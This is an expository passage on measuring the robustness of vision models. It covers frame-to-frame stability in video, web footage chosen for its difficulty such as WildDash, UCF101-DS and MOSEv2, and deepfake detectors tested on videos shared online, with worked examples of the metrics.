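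Worst-neighbour accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread over videos. If a model is tested on ten videos with 20 neighbours each and gets 20 of the 200 frames wrong, its average accuracy is 90%. Its worst-neighbour accuracy is also 90% if all the errors are in one video, but zero if each video has two errors.

Another part of the drop comes from choosing the worst frame separately for each model. Shankar and colleagues also tested all the models on the same hard neighbours, picking for each anchor the frame that fooled the most models. Accuracy still fell substantially, but by less than with separate choices.

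Which score is more useful depends on how the model's output is used. Someone who tags whole clips can take the most common answer over many frames, so a single wrong frame does no harm. For this use, average accuracy is more relevant, and worst-neighbour accuracy is far too strict. A system that acts on every frame as it arrives can tolerate fewer errors. It can also take a majority vote, but a vote over five frames centred on the current one delays the output by two frames, or 67 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. Shankar and colleagues mention reports that flickering classifications contributed to a fatal collision involving an experimental self-driving car.

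### What the human review changed

Shankar and colleagues scored the fine-tuned ResNet-152 with and without the review. The drops they report for the reviewed frames (14.4 and 8.9 points) don't match the accuracies beside them, so the last column below gives the difference between the two accuracies.

| Test set | Frames | Anchor accuracy | Worst-neighbour accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
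| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Before review | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | After review | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 |
| YTBB-Robust | Before review | 88.1% | 78.1% | 10.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | After review | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 |

Having people remove the pairs that looked different reduced the drop by 1.6 points on the first set and 1.8 on the second, whereas the paper gives 1.8 and 1.1. Either way, most of the drop remained, so large changes in the scene explain only a small part of it. That part may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the review also left fewer neighbours per anchor, and a model is more likely to get all of them right when there are fewer.

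The reviewed sets are better for testing whether a model is fragile, since a person would give the same answer on every frame. However, the review removes too much for estimating performance on casual video, because reviewers rejected frames with the fast motion and sudden blur typical of phone footage. The figures from before the review were calculated with those frames included, but also with wrong labels, so neither version gives a reliable estimate of performance on casual video.

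Shankar and colleagues also tested whether compression causes the flicker. When they excluded the frames that a compressed video stores as changes to earlier frames, the drop shrank from 14.6 to 10.2 points. They call such differences modest and conclude that compression is not a major cause. The test is weak evidence either way, because it kept only 415 of the 1,109 anchors. It probably also left fewer neighbours per anchor, which by itself makes the drop smaller.

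The time covered by k = 10 also varies, because k counts frames. The ImageNet-Vid videos range from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames last more than a second in the slowest video and about a sixth of a second in the fastest. Most of the videos run at 25 to 30 frames per second, so this has little effect on the published averages. It would matter in a set that mixes screen recordings at low frame rates with slow-motion phone clips, and a tester using such a set would do better to fix the window in seconds.

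### Why a smaller drop can be misleading

Developers can make the drop smaller without making the model more useful. In a later version of the study, published in 2021, Shankar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the worst frame near each training frame to try to raise worst-neighbour accuracy directly. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same network, this reduced the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 15.1 to 6.4 points, but it also reduced anchor accuracy from 80.8% to 36.2% and worst-neighbour accuracy from 65.7% to 29.8%.

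The new model kept 82% of its anchor accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame, and the ordinary model kept 81%. The new model's accuracy fell by fewer points mostly because its anchor accuracy was lower to begin with.

To separate stability from accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness. It is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that one would expect from its score on the standard test set:

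ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the standard and shifted sets, and β gives the acc₂ expected for a given acc₁. To find β, Taori and colleagues converted the accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet models to log-odds (the logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones), plotted acc₂ against acc₁, and fitted a straight line. On this scale, going from 95% to 97% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 52%, which makes sense because it removes a much larger share of the errors.

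For neighbouring frames, the standard set is the anchors and the shifted set is the worst neighbours. Suppose a model gets 80% on anchors, and the line predicts 65% on worst neighbours for that accuracy. If the model gets 70% on worst neighbours, its effective robustness is 5 points. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its accuracy drops by 15 points, because ordinary models with the same anchor accuracy drop as much.

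A bad model can also be above the line and so have high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether each specially trained model is more accurate on the shifted set than the version without the special training. They call this gain in accuracy relative robustness, but Schiappa and colleagues use the same name for a ratio.

### Results for 204 models

Taori and colleagues scored 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, including both video sets. Some were ordinary models, some had special training for robustness, and some were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. On neighbouring frames, most of the robustness training methods left models on or close to the line.

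Adversarially trained models were the clearest exception. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This is somewhat surprising, since Gu and colleagues found that the changes between frames are far larger than those in adversarial training. But the worst-neighbour accuracy of adversarially trained ResNet-50 models was on average 8.5 and 0.7 points lower, respectively, than that of ordinary ones, so a user would usually have been better off with the ordinary model.

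Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) combined high accuracy with a clear gain in stability. Its effective robustness was 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. It was trained partly on pseudo-labels for images from a collection of 300 million. One model is not enough to show whether the amount of data, the pseudo-labels or the design caused the gain.

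Taori and colleagues also used the anchors alone to measure the shift from photographs to video frames. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs explained 95% of the variation in models' accuracy on the anchors in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 83% in YTBB-Robust, where the classes match the ImageNet classes less closely. Ordinary models that score better on photographs generally score better on video too, but their accuracy is still lower on the video frames.

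### Whether synthetic damage can replace video

Labelled video is expensive, and Gu and colleagues concluded that synthetic distortions of single frames can help predict a model's stability on real neighbouring frames. They applied ten distortions to the anchor frames and measured each model's conditional accuracy. Across their 24 models, robustness to small shifts of the image had a correlation of 0.97 with robustness to neighbouring frames, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. The correlations for changes in saturation and hue were nearly as strong.

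Taori and colleagues found much weaker correlations for colour, from 0.1 to 0.5 by their summary. Their figures are correlations between two kinds of effective robustness, so they leave out the part that standard accuracy predicts. The next table compares the studies for individual distortions.

| Distortion | Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Taori and colleagues, YTBB-Robust |
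|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 0.97 | no result | no result |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Hue | 0.95 | no result | no result |
| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The main reason for the disagreement is probably accuracy. A more accurate model tends to do better on both recoloured and neighbouring frames, so the two scores rise together even if colour has nothing to do with stability. When two quantities are related only through a third, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with the third. If saturation robustness and video robustness each correlated with accuracy at 0.98 and had no other connection, they would correlate with each other at about 0.96. Conditional accuracy removes only part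 of this effect, because a more accurate model is also more likely to be right on a neighbour after being right on the anchor.

The mix of models in Gu and colleagues' study adds to this problem. Twelve were pretrained on ImageNet and twelve were not, and the least accurate pretrained model beat the most accurate of the others by 3.5 points. Two separate clusters of models can produce a high overall correlation even when the correlation within each cluster is weak.

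The studies also tested different kinds of models. Gu and colleagues trained ordinary networks in a uniform way. Taori and colleagues excluded ordinary models from their correlations, leaving only those with special training or extra data. Adversarially trained models may account for much of the pattern in that group, because they are unusually stable on neighbouring frames but become worse at handling changes in contrast. This would explain the negative correlations for contrast, and could also explain why accuracy under adversarial attack was the strongest predictor on both video sets, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.70.

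Data cleaning is another difference. Taori and colleagues used the reviewed frames, whereas the earlier study used frames that nobody had checked.

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of saturation more directly, using a model trained on pictures with altered saturation. Its accuracy fell by 1% when they changed the saturation, compared with 12% for a model without this training. On neighbouring video frames, its accuracy fell by 18% and the other model's by 19%. Making the model robust to saturation therefore did almost nothing for its stability on video. This is only one model, but it is a better test of cause than any of the correlations.

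The colour tests are therefore of little practical use as a substitute. Someone choosing between ordinary models can use standard accuracy, which probably gives most of the same information and requires no distortions. For specially trained models, the colour tests are unreliable, and a developer who trains on the distortion can raise the score without improving performance on video. Small shifts of the image, the best proxy in the earlier study, remain an open question because Taori and colleagues did not test them.

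### CLIP on the same frames

The 2021 version of the study by Shankar and colleagues adds CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP can classify images zero-shot, meaning that it compares each image with the class names and needs no training on labelled examples for the task.

CLIP had by far the best scores on both sets. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% on anchors to 89.2% on worst neighbours for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and from 95.2% to 88.5% for YTBB-Robust. These drops of 6.1 and 6.7 points were smaller than the fine-tuned ResNet-152's drops of 14.6 and 8.2 points.

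CLIP's advantage in stability disappears on the log-odds scale. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, CLIP gave about 20 right answers for each wrong one on anchors and about 8 on worst neighbours, so its odds fell by a factor of 2.5. The ResNet-152's odds fell from 5.6 to 2.4, a factor of 2.4. For the 45 older classifiers, the factor ranges from about 1.7 to 2.4. On YTBB-Robust, it is 2.6 for CLIP and 2.4 for the ResNet-152. CLIP's smaller drop in accuracy is therefore about what we would expect from its higher accuracy, if the trend among the older models continues up to 95%. The higher accuracy still benefits users, because CLIP was right on every neighbour for many more anchors.

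*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports a more favourable result on a different question: how accuracy on ImageNet photographs compares with accuracy on seven other sets. These include the two video sets, for which the paper averages anchor and worst-neighbour accuracy. Zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet and the other sets. CLIP may therefore lose much less accuracy than older models when tested on video instead of photographs, yet be no steadier from one frame to the next than its accuracy would predict.

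Part of that gain comes from the class names. An ImageNet model has no class for "person", so testers count its output as correct for a person if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can use the word "person" itself. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets. This can't explain CLIP's lead over the ResNet-152 on the video datasets, because that network had been trained on the classes those datasets use.

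Training CLIP's final layer on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but did not significantly change its accuracy on the video sets. Taori and colleagues found a relation between the two scores that holds across ordinary models, but it need not hold when someone adapts one model to ImageNet.

Artificial sequences give a different ranking. ImageNet-P consists of short sequences that software makes from a photograph by gradually shifting, tilting, blurring or brightening it. Its score, the flip rate, is how often a model's answer changes from one frame to the next, scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 100. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports a score of 113.7 for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP and 53.0 for a standard ResNet-50, so CLIP's answers changed about twice as often.

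There are several possible reasons for the reversal. The CLIP model tested on the real frames was a much larger transformer, and size seems to matter, since a larger CLIP network scored 76.8 on ImageNet-P. The artificial sequences use 1,000 narrow classes, including many dog breeds, while the video sets use 30 or fewer broad ones. A switch from one breed of terrier to another counts as a flip on ImageNet-P but doesn't affect accuracy on the broad class "dog". The flip rate also counts switches between two wrong answers.

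### Stability in newer video models

Researchers still measure frame-to-frame stability, now also for models that output a value for every pixel. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) uses a score called mVC-t, for video consistency over t frames. The score is calculated from the pixels whose correct label stays the same over t consecutive frames, and it is the share of them whose predicted label also stays the same. If a pixel shows road in eight consecutive frames and the model labels it "road" seven times and "pavement" once, that pixel counts as unstable for t = 8.

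Some outputs are continuous and never stay exactly the same, so the study sets a tolerance. Between consecutive frames, the predicted direction of a surface may change by up to 5.6 degrees, and the predictions for its own colour and its shading may each change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These limits catch sudden flicker but not slow drift. A colour value that rises by 0.09 per frame passes every comparison, although it has changed by 0.9 after ten frames.

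By this definition, a model that labels every pixel "road" in every frame is perfectly stable. Worst-neighbour accuracy does not have this weakness, because it requires the right answer on each frame. A stability score therefore needs to be reported with an accuracy score, and the same caution applies when testers use consistency in place of labels.

The neighbouring-frame test would also suit video-language models, many of which process only a small sample of a video's frames. A tester could shift the sampling points by a tenth of a second, ask the same question again, and count how often a right answer becomes wrong. As with the image classifiers, people would need to check that the answer is still visible in the new frames.

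## Web video searched out for being difficult

Neighbouring frames can only reveal errors under conditions that the test videos contain. If none of the videos shows fog or a street at night, testers need footage from elsewhere. They decide which conditions are likely to cause trouble, search the web for examples, label what they find, and compare a model's score on this footage with its score on a standard test set. The footage is real, so it can include things that software can't easily add to a clean clip, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle. But the scenes differ from those in the standard test set, which makes a drop in the score harder to explain.

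### Search words for unusual actions

Schiappa and colleagues built UCF101-DS by searching YouTube for videos of 47 of the 101 action classes in UCF101. Each search combined a class name with up to two randomly chosen terms for an unusual condition, such as "fog", "costume" or "upside down". Some searches also included a general word such as "prank" or "reaction". They kept videos that were shorter than a minute and at least 256 pixels wide and high, discarded unsuitable ones by hand, and cut the rest into clips of less than ten seconds. They also checked that each video showed the action. The dataset contains 4,708 clips from 536 videos.

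The set's 63 "distribution shifts" are the search terms, and some are near duplicates. "Indoor" and "indoors" count as two shifts, as do "unusual" and the misspelling "unsual". The number of clips per group also varies greatly. Point of view, which includes terms such as "go pro" and "shaky", has 992 clips and lighting has 616, but age has only 47.

Searching for difficult conditions by keyword favours videos whose uploaders thought those conditions worth mentioning. Someone who films a haircut in a dim kitchen probably won't put "low light" in the title, so a search for those words will miss much of the ordinary dark footage on YouTube.

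Schiappa and colleagues tested a convolutional network, ResNet50, and a transformer, MViT, both pretrained on Kinetics-400 and then trained on UCF101. MViT generally did better on the web clips, including those with obstructed views or unusual scenery. ResNet50 did better on changes in playback speed and on clips of children and old people. Neither was reliably robust. In one long video of high jumps, MViT recognised the action in 14 of 31 clips and ResNet50 in 9. In a haircut video, MViT recognised it in 32 of 76 clips and ResNet50 in 18.

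The result for age is weak evidence. The dataset has almost nine clips per video on average, so the 47 age clips may come from only five or six videos. Errors on clips from the same video are likely to be correlated, as they are for neighbouring frames. The haircut video alone has 76 clips, more than the whole age group, though it is unclear how a video of under a minute could yield that many unless they overlap or last less than a second. Averaging within each video first, then across videos, would stop a few long videos from dominating the score.

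The models' ranking also depended on training. When Schiappa and colleagues trained the models on clips with synthetic noise and rotation, ResNet50's accuracy on the web clips rose by roughly a fifth, judging by their robustness scores. MViT's accuracy fell by nearly half, so ResNet50 overtook it. Training on synthetic corruption can help or harm performance on real video, depending on the model.

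### A hazard list for driving cameras

A test built from search words covers only what the testers think of. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2018) used a more systematic method for dashcam video, starting from CV-HAZOP, a public checklist of more than 1,000 things that can impair a computer vision program. The checklist adapts hazard and operability analysis, an engineering method for finding possible causes of failure.

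The researchers first defined the task, which was to give every pixel in a forward-facing driving image a class such as road, person or sky. They removed hazards that didn't apply, including most effects that develop over time, because the model sees only one image. They rewrote the others for driving and grouped those with similar effects, since a blurred image often doesn't reveal whether movement or bad focus caused the blur. This left ten groups:

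- blur
- snow or other changes to the road's appearance
- lens distortion
- a visible car bonnet
- objects hidden behind others
- overexposure
- underexposure
- rain, fog and other particles
- dirt or reflections on the windscreen
- uncommon versions of familiar objects

The frames come from YouTube dashcam videos chosen for having at least one hazard and either a free licence or the uploader's permission. From about 1,800 candidate frames, 70 were selected for a public set and 141 for a hidden test. Each frame has a rating of "none", "low" or "high" for every hazard group.

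These ratings make it possible to compare scores within the dataset. The score is mean IoU, the intersection over union for each class averaged over classes. The impact of a hazard is then:

impact = 1 − min(low, high)/max(none, low)

Here "none", "low" and "high" are the scores on frames with each rating. (The paper prints the formula with "none" and "high" swapped, but its results follow this version.) One model scored 32.2 on frames without overexposure, 23.5 on frames with a little and 17.0 on frames with a lot. The impact is 1 − 17.0/32.2, or 0.47.

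The same model scored 31.0 on frames without blur, 28.6 on slightly blurred ones and 32.8 on very blurred ones. The formula gives blur an impact of 0.08, and the paper lists blur among the high-impact hazards, even though the model did best on the most blurred frames. It is more likely that the very blurred frames showed easier scenes by chance, which can easily happen when 141 frames are split into three groups.

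Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, enlarged the dataset to 5,032 frames. WildDash 2 uses dashcam videos from more than 150 countries, with extra searches for difficult scenes and neglected regions. The task is now panoptic segmentation, in which the model labels every pixel and also separates individual people and vehicles. The score is panoptic quality (PQ):

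PQ = (mean IoU of matched segments) × TP/(TP + ½FP + ½FN)

TP is the number of predicted segments that match a true segment of the same class with an IoU above 0.5, FP is the number of unmatched predictions, and FN is the number of true segments the model missed. With six matches at a mean IoU of 0.8, two unmatched predictions and two missed segments, PQ is 0.8 × 6/8, or 0.6.

The larger dataset allowed the researchers to test whether each hazard's effect could be due to chance. For a model trained on Mapillary Vistas, a worldwide collection of street images, changes to the road's appearance had the largest effect, lowering PQ by 46.6%. Blur lowered it by 22.6%. Both effects were statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the hazards caused the drops. Snow-covered roads, for example, may be more common in rural scenes with few familiar landmarks.

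The searches found strong lens distortion in only 0.1% of frames, so its effect remains unknown. Starting from a list of conditions makes such gaps easy to see, while a dataset built from search words has no list to check against.

### Images that a model should decline to label

WildDash also has negative images, for which a model should often decline to answer. The original hidden test has 15 of them, including an aquarium, an anthill, a black screen with an error message, and an upside-down street. They test whether a model can detect that an image is outside the conditions it was designed for.

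Some negative images still contain things that a model can label correctly. For these, Zendel and colleagues accept either the right label or "invalid". In the image of the upside-down street, a model gets credit for marking a road pixel as "road" or "invalid", but not as "sky". If no class fits a pixel, only "invalid" is correct.

A program that labels every pixel invalid would get a perfect score on the negatives but zero on ordinary driving images, where that label counts as an error. The leaderboard therefore reports both scores and an overall average. *Learning Semantic Segmentation from Multiple Datasets with Label Shifts* (2022) reports that on WildDash 2, the model from *MSeg* (2021), trained on several merged datasets, scored 38.7 on ordinary images, 24.7 on negatives and 35.2 overall.

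Many segmentation models always choose one of the known classes because ordinary tests reward guessing. *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* (2018) reports that the WildDash website suggests marking a pixel invalid if the model's highest class probability is below some threshold. Models can also learn to reject unfamiliar content through a separate output trained to detect it. *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) trained such an output by pasting ImageNet pictures into driving scenes as examples of what to reject. Its models beat all earlier published entries on WildDash's negative images and also had the highest mean IoU on ordinary images. Learning to reject unfamiliar content therefore need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, although training on WildDash's public images may have contributed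 to that result.

A low score on negatives doesn't always mean a model is confused. The model in *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022) scored best on ordinary WildDash 2 images but lost the overall lead because of the negatives. Its example outputs suggest it labelled more real objects in the negatives than its rivals did. Someone searching odd footage might prefer this behaviour, but a car that should hand control to the driver needs a model that declines to label such images.

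### Objects that disappear and come back

*MOSEv2* has 5,024 videos for testing whether a model can follow an object, including 2,149 from an earlier version of the dataset. The researchers filmed the rest or took them from copyright-free videos online. They favoured videos with crowds of similar objects, targets that vanish and return, bad weather, darkness, and cuts between shots. Some videos also require outside knowledge, for example to identify the target square on a Rubik's cube after the cube turns. The researchers rejected videos in which neither the camera nor the objects moved, and trimmed simple frames from the beginning and end of others.

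The large version of SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, scored 90.7 J&F on DAVIS 2017 and 50.9 on MOSEv2. The tests did not include its successor, SAM 3, so they don't show how well current models do.

MOSEv2 also reports separate scores for different parts of a video, using the stricter version of F, which adjusts its tolerance to the object's size. In one example, the predicted and true masks of a chopstick didn't overlap at all, yet the usual F was 0.91, while the stricter version was 0. SAM 2's main weakness was finding the target again after it disappeared. It scored 74.6 before the target first disappeared, 64.5 while it was absent, and 27.1 after it returned.

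Length alone doesn't explain the low scores. A smaller SAM 2 model scored 82.3 on long videos from another dataset, LVOSv2, but 42.5 on those from MOSEv2, although both groups average just under 600 frames. In LVOSv2, fewer targets return after disappearing, and each target has fewer similar objects around it.

The smaller model had more trouble with shot changes and tasks that needed outside knowledge than with bad weather or darkness. It scored 34.0 when the video cut between shots and 27.8 when the task needed outside knowledge, compared with 46.0 on MOSEv2 as a whole. On objects in difficult environments, including rain, snow, night and underwater scenes, it scored 52.6. A single object can belong to several of these groups, so the scores don't measure the separate effect of each condition. Still, testing a tracker only on simulated rain and noise would probably miss its worst failures.

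### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Testers can avoid searching the web by using two existing datasets. For action recognition, they might train a model on UCF101 or HMDB51 and test it on Kinetics clips of actions that are also in the training set. The Kinetics clips already have labels, and nobody selected them for being difficult.

The classes need to match across datasets. "High jump" means much the same in UCF101 and Kinetics, but HMDB51 has a general "climb" class where Kinetics has separate classes for climbing a rope, a ladder and a tree. The tester has to merge such classes or leave them out. The model should also choose from the same classes in both tests, since picking one of 12 actions is easier than picking one of 101. The model must not have trained on Kinetics, which rules out the many published UCF101 and HMDB51 models that were pretrained on it.

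Training on one dataset and testing on another, in one direction only, can't separate a mismatch between the datasets from a difference in difficulty. It is better to train a model on each dataset and test each model on both. Zendel and colleagues did this in 2018 with Mapillary and Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly German city streets. The table gives mean IoU. The first two models were trained on about the same number of images.

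| Training data | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on Mapillary | Tested on WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 63.8 | 30.3 | 15.4 |
| Part of Mapillary | 44.8 | 50.2 | 27.4 |
| All public Mapillary images | 46.3 | 52.3 | 29.8 |

The model trained on Cityscapes scored 33.5 points lower on Mapillary than on Cityscapes. The model trained on part of Mapillary scored only 5.4 points lower on Cityscapes than on Mapillary. Mapillary seems to be the harder test, which makes the first drop larger and the second smaller. If the effects simply add up, the mismatch between training and test data lowers scores by about 19.5 points in either direction, and Mapillary's extra difficulty lowers them by about 14. Someone who had run only the first test might have attributed the whole 33.5 points to distribution shift.

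The WildDash column compares models on the same images with the same labels, so differences in score must come from the models. Replacing Cityscapes with a similar number of Mapillary images raised the score by 12 points, while using all the public Mapillary images added only 2.4 more. The variety of the training images seems to have mattered more than their number. *MSeg* supports this because its model led the original WildDash leaderboard with 48.3, ahead of models whose developers had used WildDash images in training.

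### Why a score may be lower on difficult video

A model can score lower on a new dataset because the items are harder, the labels follow different rules, or the footage differs from the model's training data. Comparing its score with its score on a standard test set measures the combined effect of these differences.

Label rules can matter even when two datasets use the same class names. Mapillary's written rules put pickups in the "truck" class, but when Zendel and colleagues relabelled its vehicles for WildDash 2, they found 2,654 pickups labelled as cars and 33 as trucks. A model trained on those labels will learn to call a pickup a car and lose points on any dataset that follows the written rule. *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018) notes that the original WildDash also had inconsistent labels for cars and trucks, and for terrain and vegetation. Its developers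 therefore used a score based on broad categories such as "vehicle". On WildDash 2, the Mapillary model's PQ was 37.6 for exact classes and 57.7 for broad categories. Part of that gap comes from real mistakes, such as confusing a bus with a truck, so the gap is only an upper limit on the points lost to this kind of labelling disagreement.

The number of classes can also affect a score. The same Mapillary model had a PQ of 35.1 on Mapillary and 37.6 on WildDash 2, yet Zendel and colleagues describe the WildDash 2 result as a drop that shows the new dataset is harder. Mapillary has 64 classes and the WildDash 2 score uses 26, which probably raised the WildDash 2 score, so the two overall scores can't show which dataset is harder. But the model also did better on WildDash 2 for vans and pickups, the two classes with a separate score on both datasets.

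Training a model on the new data is a useful control because it reduces the mismatch in both footage and label rules. Zendel and colleagues trained the Mapillary model further on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 images. Its PQ rose from 37.6 to 42.2 on WildDash 2 but fell from 35.1 to 34.1 on Mapillary. Better training data could therefore have prevented at least some of the model's errors on WildDash 2.

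The same control gives a very different result on MOSEv2, where the large SAM 2 model scored 50.7 before any training on the dataset and 50.9 afterwards. Most of the 40-point gap between DAVIS and MOSEv2 therefore seems to come from harder videos rather than unfamiliar footage, at least for this model and training method. The standard training used sequences of only eight frames, which may be too short to teach a model to recognise an object after a long absence. The researchers raised the score to 55.6 with longer sequences, a better selection of remembered frames and other changes.

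As with damaged clips, human scores can show whether the clips contain enough information. Suppose people recognise 98% of actions in standard clips and 80% in the difficult ones. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, most of that drop may come from clips that nobody can recognise. If people still recognise 97% of actions in the difficult clips, the information is there and the model failed to use it, either because the footage is unfamiliar or because the task is hard for a model of its design.

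Human scores are comparable to a model's only if people work without knowing the answer. The researchers who checked the UCF101-DS videos knew which action to look for. The MOSEv2 annotators could watch the whole video in advance and had SAM 2 to help them draw the masks. Their work shows that people can label the footage, but it doesn't measure how well people would do under the model's conditions.

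For datasets like UCF101-DS, testers could also run the same YouTube searches without the words describing unusual conditions and process the results in the same way. If a model gets 90% on UCF101, 80% on clips from the plain searches and 60% on clips from the original searches, the 20-point drop between the two sets of searches is associated with the unusual conditions. The other 10 points come from general differences between UCF101 and recent YouTube clips.

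### Why these scores are not failure rates

Every dataset collected for its difficulty overrepresents hard cases. WildDash, for example, was designed to cover edge cases rather than a typical distribution of driving scenes. In WildDash 2, 41% of frames have a "high" rating for hidden objects because the researchers wanted a balanced mix of hazards.

Weighting each group of clips by how often it occurs in use would solve only part of the problem. A user might know that 20% of their clips are dark, but the dark clips in UCF101-DS came from searches that combined night-time words with action names. Those clips may be darker, stranger or more heavily edited than the user's own, so a model's accuracy on them may differ from its accuracy on ordinary dark clips, even if the 20% is exact.

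Comparisons between models are safer, since every model gets the same items and labels. But the model that does better on a difficult dataset may not be better for a particular user. ResNet50 beat MViT on changes in playback speed but lost on most other conditions, so a lead on slow-motion clips would matter little to someone who never films in slow motion.

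## Deepfake detectors tested on video that circulated online

Searching the web for hard cases works when testers know which conditions to look for. That is difficult with deepfakes, videos generated or altered with AI, because the people who make them keep changing their tools. Developers have reported near-perfect scores on fakes made by researchers, so deepfake detection is a good case for comparing laboratory results with results on video that people shared online.

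### Face swaps posted by their makers

Pu, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, tested seven detectors on face-swap videos from YouTube and the Chinese site Bilibili. They found YouTube channels by searching for words such as "deepfake" and "faceswap" and by following links from two Reddit forums. On Bilibili they searched for "zao", the name of a face-swapping phone app. They left out pornography, kept only videos with a search word in the title or description, and checked by hand that each one showed a swapped face. This gave them 1,869 videos, totalling nearly 49 hours.

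For comparison, they sampled videos from six research datasets. In those datasets, every frame of a fake video contains a swapped face, and at least 92% of the videos show only one person's face. About 26% of the online videos have several faces, and some consist mostly of unaltered footage. Among the YouTube videos whose makers named a tool, 94% were made with DeepFaceLab, which none of the research datasets used.

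Detectors usually score single frames, so a tester has to combine the frame scores into one score for the video. Averaging works for laboratory fakes, where every frame is fake, but it can miss online videos that are only partly fake. If two frames out of ten contain a fake face and score 0.9, and the other eight score 0.1, the average is 0.26 and the video passes as real. Pu and colleagues took the highest face score in each frame, then averaged only the highest-scoring frames. For each detector and dataset, they used whatever share of frames gave the best result, so their figures are optimistic.

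The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision (here, the share of flagged videos that are fake) and recall (the share of fakes that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

About half of the online test videos are fake, so a program that flags every video as fake would have about 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 67 out of 100.

| Detector | FaceForensics++ | Six research datasets pooled | Online videos |
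|---|---|---|---|
| CapsuleForensics | 95 | 66 | 77 |
| Xception | 100 | 60 | 66 |
| DSP-FWA | 93 | 72 | 76 |
| MesoNet | 67 | 55 | 74 |

CapsuleForensics did best on the online videos, with a recall of 86% and a precision of 69%. With equal numbers of real and fake videos, that means it wrongly flagged about 39% of the real ones. Xception did slightly worse than a program that flags every video as fake.

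CapsuleForensics and Xception were trained on FaceForensics++ and did very well on it, but both scored lower on the pooled research datasets than on the online videos, so the table doesn't show that online fakes are especially hard. Xception scored 38 on Celeb-DF, a research dataset. These detectors seem to have learned the traces of particular generation methods, so fakes from another laboratory can fool them as easily as fakes from YouTube.

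Retraining supports this explanation. When Pu and colleagues retrained CapsuleForensics on 50 of the online fakes and 120 real videos from the research datasets, its F1 on online videos rose from 77 to 91, and the share of real videos it wrongly flagged fell to about 14%. Retraining it on 240 fake and 240 real videos from the research datasets lowered its F1 on online videos to 71. The winning model from a public contest with more than 2,000 entries, trained on about 100,000 laboratory fakes, scored 81. A few relevant examples can evidently help more than many irrelevant ones, though not for every network. The F1 of MesoNet, which is less than a hundredth the size of CapsuleForensics, fell from 74 to 62 after retraining on the 50 online fakes.

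A detector's performance can also differ widely between racial groups, which an average doesn't show. On faces from the YouTube videos, CapsuleForensics had an F1 score of 72 for white people, 74 for Black people and 48 for Asian people. The group labels are approximate because another model assigned them.

The main limitation of this study is that most of the fakes came from people who openly called them deepfakes or named the app. In *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild*, Cho, Le and colleagues (2023) similarly collected 2,000 videos from four platforms, searching in English, Korean, Chinese and Russian. They kept only videos whose titles clearly identified them as deepfakes. About 45% of their TikTok videos showed famous people in dance clips. People who want to deceive viewers are unlikely to put "deepfake" in the title, so both collections probably contain little fraud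 or propaganda.

### Videos that somebody doubted

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) collected videos that viewers suspected were fake. Most came through TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where people could submit a link or a file to be checked for AI manipulation. Journalists and fact-checkers were its main users from April 2024, and it opened to the public in September. Users of X could also submit a post by tagging a bot. The researchers added posts that X users had flagged as possibly manipulated in Community Notes, which are notes that correct or explain posts.

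The dataset has 1,072 real and 964 fake videos, totaling 45 hours. Its videos, images and audio come from 88 websites. Like the fake videos, the real ones were included because someone suspected they were fake, which makes them a harder test than randomly chosen genuine footage.

Chandra and colleagues removed videos without realistic human faces, since most detectors look for altered faces. A face-detection program screened the videos first, and people checked those in which it found no faces. A team of seven then labelled each video "real", "fake" or "unknown". They looked for the original source, read reports by fact-checking organisations such as Snopes, and examined details such as whether the lips matched the sound. A video counted as fake if AI had generated or altered any part of it. A genuine clip with a misleading caption counted as real, and so did a dubbed video, unless AI had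 changed the mouth to match the new words.

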